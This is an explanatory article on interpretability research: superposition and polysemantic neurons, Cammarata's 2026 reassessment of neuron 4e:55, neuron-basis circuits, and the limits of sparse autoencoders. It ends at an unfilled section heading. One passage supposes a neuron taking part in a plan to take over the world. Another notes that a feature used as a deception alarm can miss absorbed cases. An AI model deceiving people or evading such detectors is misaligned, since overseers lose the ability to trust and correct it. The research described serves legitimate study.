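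Some evidence now comes from real language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of open models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Each token in the vocabulary had its own vector, and the vectors overlapped. The overlap shrank in proportion to 1/m as the model's width m grew, as a simple geometric argument predicts. Some overlap is unavoidable because tens of thousands of tokens have to fit into a few thousand dimensions. But these vectors are in the residual stream's space, so the result doesn't settle whether MLP neurons are also in superposition.

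### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if the layer has plenty of room. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If a layer has two neurons and two features that lie along the diagonals, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Bau and colleagues produced this situation deliberately when they rotated AlexNet's activations. The other two cases are features that have no single direction because the network represents them non-linearly, and representations that the network composes without any discrete features.

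How researchers look for features depends on why a neuron responds to several things. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, a researcher needs to find as many directions as there are neurons. With superposition there are more directions than neurons, so researchers train sparse autoencoders with large dictionaries to look for them.

### The V-shape reading

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit from the car detector to the dog neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread both that circuit and neuron 4e:55, though he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

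He had looked hundreds of times at the images that activate 4e:55. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he recalls wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might all show, and concluding that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

Images of other objects support this reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes reduce the activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not activate for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. The flames and pool tables are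 the strongest evidence, because a detector for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. The reading fits less obviously with the furry legs on the 2020 list.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than saying that 4e:55 detects V shapes in general, and it is easier to reconcile with the eyes and whiskers in the neuron's visualisations. It still contradicts the 2020 claim that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common.

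Other neurons seem to work similarly. Cammarata counts more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Shared poses could also explain why a car detector connects to neurons that mostly respond to dogs, since a car and a dog can face the same way.

Cammarata argues that if the network stored "car" as a combination of the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to respond to that combination. He now reports that none does, so he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He also says the car circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw. He knows of no other published example, so a general theory about neural networks rested on very few cases.

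Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it mixes unrelated things. Another neuron, in a frontier model, activated mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" in those too.

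Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

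This is harder to explain by superposition than the V shape is. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, because the number of neurons and the things to learn were the same. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, although a shortage of neurons should have pushed those networks to pack more unrelated features together. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

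The result depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret, and someone who still considers 4e:55 a mixture might get a lower figure. But architectural details could plausibly matter this much, since Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation alone removed many of AlexNet's detectors.

AlexNet provides some evidence against studying individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely, and people found them easier to interpret. So carefully chosen mixtures of AlexNet's neurons seem to do better than the neurons themselves, even though random mixtures did worse. But AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits for InceptionV1's cleaner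 neurons.

### New counts in language models

Earlier counts found few interpretable neurons in language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) were interpretable. That same year, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable neurons were in a small one-layer model, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

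Cammarata has since studied GPT-2 XL again with newer AI tools. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. An automatic description can fail to predict a neuron's activations even if the neuron has one main meaning.

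For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is higher. He counts "poles" instead of neurons. In Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream with its sign reversed, so each neuron has two poles that can do different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have "one main job", though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. A neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs counts here as two single-job poles, so the share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower.

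Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on several choices, above all on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it. For example, one neuron responds to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools can also miss what a neuron's responses have in common. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

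thezvi considers the work a real contribution but objects to comparing 1.7% with 90%, because the two figures don't measure the same thing. They also come from different models. The GPT-2 XL sample is the better comparison, although it removes only the second of these problems.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, came out on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP networks. To test how much weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these networks to zero on every run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations.

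Next, Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into "modes" by which neurons cause the activation and which use it, not by whether the texts look alike. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

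- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. For strong activations, these predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- Texts written to fit a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

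The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. A description that mentions Colorado will do well on this test even if the neuron responds equally to Utah. The token-by-token test is more demanding, because the predictions must be good enough to replace the neuron's real activations.

### Objections to the new reading

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through a chain of associations, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything.

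Cammarata replies, in effect, that why a neuron responds to several things matters more than where one meaning ends and another begins. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer has no good explanation for it yet. He also suggests that a neuron with two or three meanings is still a single unit, because the network treats those meanings as similar. The November paper avoids part of the dispute by grouping activations according to what they do in the network. This gives Nanda a more precise claim to examine, but a weaker one than the essay's, because it replaces "one meaning" with "a small set of functions".

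Nanda also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects, which might play some part in a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Understanding each neuron's main function would not reveal this. Weak activations hardly affect the average prediction error, but an average over ordinary text can hide rare inputs for which they are essential. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) similarly argues that the choice of prompts matters, because part of the original motivation for interpretability was to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

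Two other critics appeared in MIT Technology Review's coverage, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. For the language models, "hunch" was a fair description in October, when the estimates were preliminary, but the November experiments are more than that, even if one disputes their conclusions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%. A list of what each neuron responds to could be nearly complete and still leave most of the computation unexplained, because the neurons work in combination.

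### Circuits made of neurons

Independent work supports the view that neurons are a good unit of analysis for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many neurons and how many sparse autoencoder features are needed to explain a piece of behaviour. If features were spread over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of sparse autoencoder features.

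Researchers tested proposed circuits, or sets of neurons, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept a circuit's neurons, set everything else to its average activation, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. Then they disabled the circuit and kept the rest. A perfect circuit would preserve the whole preference when kept alone, and disabling it would eliminate the preference.

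Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders over neurons, partly, according to Arora and colleagues, because researchers had measured the output of the MLP layer. The matrix W₂ has already mixed all the layer's neurons into each coordinate of that output. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step, circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, which made the neurons as sparse a basis as the autoencoder's features.

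In another task, the model had to work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state, and manipulating them changed the model's answer.

These results are evidence against heavy superposition in MLP layers, but they concern grammar, where superposition is less likely. In the toy model, frequent and important features are the last to share dimensions, and the difference between singular and plural is among the most frequent features in text. Rare features, such as an obscure person or a little-used programming library, would be a harder test.

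Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. A neuron adds the same vector, scaled up or down, regardless of what activated it, so if it served two unrelated features, it would tend to push the model towards both at once. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons did this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

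If neurons are this clean, the overlapping token vectors in the output layers need another explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both findings are right. She expects networks to compress features in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also cites results from a Goodfire method for splitting a model into components, which showed fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, the superposition described by the 2022 toy model does occur, but in the residual stream rather than in the neurons the model was supposed to explain.

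### Observations that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test is to look for neurons that detect a hidden combination of other neurons, as Cammarata did for the car. For a concept without its own neuron, researchers could find the combination of neurons that best indicates it and check whether later weights pick out that combination. They could then remove only that combination and see whether the network gets worse at handling the concept. A few clear successes would make the superposition account credible again for neurons. Failures would be weaker evidence against it, because later layers might use the combination in a way that the search missed.

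Retraining the same network from different random starting points would also help tell these two explanations apart. If neurons combine features arbitrarily, many combinations would work almost equally well, so the combinations should change from one run to the next. But if cat faces and car fronts share a neuron because both are V-shaped, the same pairing should appear again and again across runs.

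The explanations also differ on which features should share a neuron. In the toy model, two features that share a direction interfere only when both are active, so superposition should combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not they look alike. Recursive generalisation should combine similar features, even if they often occur together. Neuron 4e:55 fits both explanations, because cats and cars look alike in one respect and seldom appear in the same photograph. Similar things that often appear together would be a better test.

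People and AI models easily find a common theme in unrelated examples, so any such test needs a control. One option would be to create fake neurons by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen real ones, and to give them to the same judges without saying that they are fake. If the judges found "one main job" in a third of the fakes, an estimate of 90% for real neurons would be much weaker evidence. Recursive generalisation can also be tested, because it predicts that the neuron for "iy" began responding to "diy" before "do it yourself". Copies of the model saved at different stages of training would show whether it did.

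## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If a network represents a feature along a direction that mixes several neurons, a researcher has to find that direction before studying it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the first network's activations while the first network's weights stay fixed. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than the layer has neurons, to allow for superposition.

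Each entry in the dictionary has a set of encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and a direction, which it adds to the sum. Papers often call the entries "features", although much of the research on sparse autoencoders is about whether the entries match features that the network represents.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector x, the encoder calculates how active each entry is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the active entries:

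f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The bias b_d is roughly the average activation vector, so the dictionary only has to describe how x differs from it. Each row of W_e belongs to one entry, and the matching column of W_d is the entry's direction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active entries, and λ sets its strength. The columns of W_d usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

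As an example, take the three arrows at 120 degrees from the toy model of superposition as the dictionary: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the rows of W_e be the same three arrows, and let b_d = (1, 1), λ = 0.1 and every number in b_e be −0.05. For x = (3, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtracting b_d gives (2, 0).
2. Multiplying by W_e gives the scores 2, −1 and −1, and adding b_e changes them to 1.95, −1.05 and −1.05.
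3. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so f = (1.95, 0, 0).
4. The decoder calculates 1.95 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.95, 1).
5. The loss is 0.05² + 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.1975.

An activation of 2 would have rebuilt x exactly, but with a slightly higher loss of 0.2. The penalty therefore makes activations a little too small. Another exact solution is f = (3, 1, 1), because the three arrows sum to zero, but its loss is 0.5. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions always allows many exact solutions, and the penalty is lower for those with less total activation.

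*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) also describes the Top-K version, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it does not shrink the activations, but the researcher must choose k in advance. Researchers typically train either kind on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and have applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

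### What the method assumes

The method assumes that each concept has a direction (the linear representation hypothesis), that the directions of several concepts in one input add up, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether directions add up in a vision transformer. They added the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture containing both. They found the same effect in ten more examples, but not when they added the pictures' pixels instead of the activations.

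There is also some evidence that sparse descriptions are easier for people to understand. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on word vectors in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a list. They were right 92% of the time for lists from a sparse method and 46% for lists from an ordinary compression method.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a sparse autoencoder can't extract every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together. A single entry that represents both reconstructs the activations just as well. In the version with a ReLU, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one entry can't pick out a concept whose examples lie in the middle of other examples, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Several entries together can, if each excludes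 the other examples on one side and no other examples lie among those of the concept. Concepts that form circles or curves raise further problems.

Two entries can point in similar directions without interfering if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two entries by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how often and how strongly both are active.

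### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1's curve detectors are a good test case because researchers have studied them closely. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers, up to mixed3b, using activations from ten positions in each training photograph. Most positions show background and have small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

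Gorton tested the curve neurons in mixed3b with drawn curves and found gaps between the orientations they responded to, although Olah and colleagues had described the neurons as covering all orientations. Some dictionary entries closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

The dictionary also split some neurons that respond to several things. One neuron responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the dictionary had separate entries for boundaries in general and boundaries with fur. Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it into three entries, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a flaw in the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The third entry became weaker and the other two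 stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the choice of λ affects how many features a neuron appears to combine.

Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim a general trend. The main experiment used only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, the one with 5 by 5 filters, and a later run on the whole layer suggested that many features are spread across branches. The encoder calculates the new curve detectors from the layer's neurons, so some of these neurons must respond at least weakly to curves in the gaps. Gorton did not test whether later layers respond to these particular combinations of neurons, the test Cammarata applied to the car detector.

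### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific entries. Where a small dictionary has one entry for mathematics, a larger one may have separate entries for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found an example in a dictionary for Google's model Gemma-2-2B, where one entry was for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another was for tokens that start with an uppercase "L" (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). This kind of splitting does little harm because both entries are easy to recognise.

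Absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" always starts with "s", so it would naturally be described with two entries, "starts with S" and "short". If the entries have perpendicular directions and each has an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. But a single entry that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "short" entry also represents the first letter and the "starts with S" entry is inactive for this one word.

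Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the entry for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present.

Absorption also occurred in Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, an entry that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s" activated on most of them but not on "short", where an entry for "short" activated instead. The "short" entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the first-letter direction as the main entry's, but the entry activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. None of the entries detected first letters as well as a simple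 probe trained on labelled examples.

This matters for anyone who wants to use an entry as an alarm. An entry that seems to detect deception could stay inactive for a particular kind of deception that has its own entry, and the examples that activate the first entry would not reveal the gap.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had about 33,000 entries and received the same text in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

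Two dictionaries can hold the same entries in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

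Comparing more runs reduced the problem but did not remove it. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Unmatched entries were harder to describe on average, but many were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore probably misses some interpretable patterns. The Top-K version varied more between runs than the version with a penalty, and larger dictionaries varied more than smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

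Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well but have few closely matching entries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its entries closely matched entries in the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

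The network may still have stable structure that different dictionaries divide differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do reappear from run to run. Within such a group, many sets of axes may describe the activations about equally well, and the random starting weights could determine which set the autoencoder learns.

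### Archetypal dictionaries

A standard sparse autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, including far from any activation vector the network produces. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, such as 0.7 of one plus 0.3 of another. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data.

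Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first group them into 32,000 clusters and use the centres. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the cluster centres and each row of W holds the weights for one entry. Λ is a small correction that lets entries move slightly outside the convex hull, because cluster centres miss the extremes of the data.

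The name comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. In everyday use, an archetype is a typical example, and the object archetypes of image networks are archetypes in roughly this sense. In archetypal analysis, the most useful archetypes are extreme cases, because mixtures of them can describe everything else. If the data were only dogs' heights, the everyday archetype would be a dog of medium height, while the mathematical archetypes would be the shortest and tallest dogs. An archetypal entry need not stand for an object. In the image network DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found entries for the shadows of dogs, for the edges of petals, and for barbers but not their customers.

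The restriction made dictionaries much more consistent. For DINOv2, the average cosine between matched entries from different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a standard Top-K autoencoder, and both versions captured about 89% of the variation in the activations. Some of this consistency may come from the set-up. The published code starts each entry at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Entries that match across runs could also be wrong.

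Fel and colleagues therefore ran two tests with known answers. In the first, they checked whether a dictionary contained the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its classes. With 32,000 entries, the average match for a ResNet was 0.31 for the standard version and 0.62 for the archetypal one (1 is a perfect match). In the second, they made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a dictionary entry that indicated whether it was present. For DINOv2, the standard version was right 81% of the time and the archetypal one 94%. The standard version's score is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set.

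### Interpretable entries from random networks

Each dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so researchers rely on language models to describe the entries and score the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high score shows that a network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

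They sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. A language model described each entry from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the entry. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every word, even when the same word appeared again. Scores then fell almost to the level expected from guessing, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

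The random networks did well because a word's vector stays recognisable as it passes through random weights. One entry from an untrained network activated on the word "trainers", and another on "papers". Such entries are easy to describe, but they reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, such as a group related to economic development, while those in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that the average score can't show whether sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, and they recommend always including a random network for comparison.

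### What an entry is evidence of

A dictionary entry with a clear description is good evidence that a pattern recurs in a layer's activations and can be read along a single direction. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the pattern as a unit, because another training run of the autoencoder may divide the same activations differently. The concept may also be present when the entry is inactive.

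Researchers have to intervene on a network to show that it uses what an entry stands for. Chanin and colleagues tested the "short" entry by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of "short". Setting the entry to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than removing any other entry. When they removed the part of the entry's direction that stands for the first letter and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, which showed that the entry affected the answer through that part. Researchers who looked only at the texts that activate the entry would have described it as "short" and missed the first-letter part.

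A successful intervention on a dictionary entry doesn't show that the entry is the right unit, since intervening on a group of neurons might have had the same effect. Arora and colleagues compared the two and found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of dictionary entries.

### Can people understand the entries?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used human participants to test dictionaries for six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four were newer foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

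Earlier studies had shown people images that activate a unit strongly and images that barely activate it, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues found that people could often answer by elimination. When they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, people were still right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. When people's scores were measured against these baselines, the ranking of the two networks reversed.

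In the new experiment, each participant saw a feature visualisation for one entry, nine images that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in those images it activated. Some participants then clicked where they expected the entry to activate in a new image. Others described the entry in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To choose comparable entries, Colin and colleagues took the same 559 images for every network and used the three entries that mattered most for classifying each image. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

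The table gives the median scores for clicks and descriptions, and the average confidence. A click score of 50 is chance level. "Match with images" is how well the descriptions fitted the images according to a separate image-text model, where chance is 0.19. "Agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions of the same entry were.

| Network | Training | Clicks | Match with images | Agreement | Confidence |
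|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on clicks, match and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's entries but worst at predicting where those entries would activate.

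The scores depend on the dictionaries as well as on the networks. Colin and colleagues trained a second dictionary for each network and found that between 50% and 84% of entries had a reasonably close match in it. Using only those entries changed the click scores by about 3 points at most, and both supervised networks stayed ahead. A more serious concern is that all the images came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, which may favour networks that learned to sort images into labelled categories.

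Colin and colleagues studied too few networks (six) to establish their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. None of the correlations between interpretability and performance was statistically significant, but those for classification and for dividing an image into labelled regions were all negative, and some were fairly strong (−0.77 in one case). More capable networks could still be somewhat harder to interpret.

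The clearest pattern was that people did better with networks whose entries activate in small, well-defined parts of an image. This locality had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores. People can point at a wheel if an entry responds to it, but they have to guess what matters when an entry responds to a large part of a street scene. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. The two models also differ in other ways, so showing that the change in training caused the improvement would take a direct experiment.

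## How language models represent concepts as directions

A sentence can be about Texas or deception without containing either word, so people often can't point to the concept in the text as they can point to a wheel in a photograph. Researchers usually look for such concepts as directions in a language model's residual stream, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special role. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

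### Analogies between words

The idea that language models represent concepts as directions is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a recurrent language model had learned for words. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was therefore similar to the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

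The same arithmetic can be applied to grammar. For "good is to better as rough is to what?", it should lead to "rougher". It gave the right answer to almost 40% of such questions, far more than guessing from a large vocabulary would. These searches normally exclude the words in the question, because the closest vector to the result is often one of them, such as "king". The steps between paired words are therefore similar, but far from identical.

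### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers used "linear representation" in three senses:

- Pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", differ by vectors that point the same way.
- A linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations.
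- Adding a direction to the activations changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

The model's last step connects the three. Let h be the residual stream after the last layer, and let each token in the vocabulary have an output vector u. Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to exp(h·u), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

The difference in brackets is the direction between the two words, and its product with h is what a linear probe would compute, so the first two senses agree.

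For the third, suppose we add a vector d to h. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" then rise by d·(u_queen − u_king). If this product is 3, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A model that gave "king" ten times the probability of "queen" would now give "queen" about twice the probability of "king".

But d should not also turn English into French. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the step from male to female words is (1, 0) and the step from English to French words is (1, 1).

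| Vector added to h | Change in log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Change in log-odds of "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 × (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |

Adding the direction used to read gender also makes French more likely. The direction that changes only gender is (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to the first direction.

Ordinary angles don't reveal which direction to add, because training doesn't fix them. One could stretch or skew all the output vectors and apply the opposite transformation to h, and every probability would stay the same while the angles changed. Park and colleagues therefore use a different inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance matrix C of the output vectors across the vocabulary:

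⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

In the example, suppose gender and language vary independently across the vocabulary, each with a variance of 1. Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying the reading direction (1, 0) by C⁻¹ gives the direction to add, (1, −1).

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts such as male to female, singular to plural and English to French. For nearly all of them, the differences between paired words pointed in similar directions. But their theory covers only the last layer, and only concepts that pairs of words can express. No such pairs define a concept like "errors in code", and the middle layers connect less directly to the vocabulary.

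### The Golden Gate Bridge and other concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

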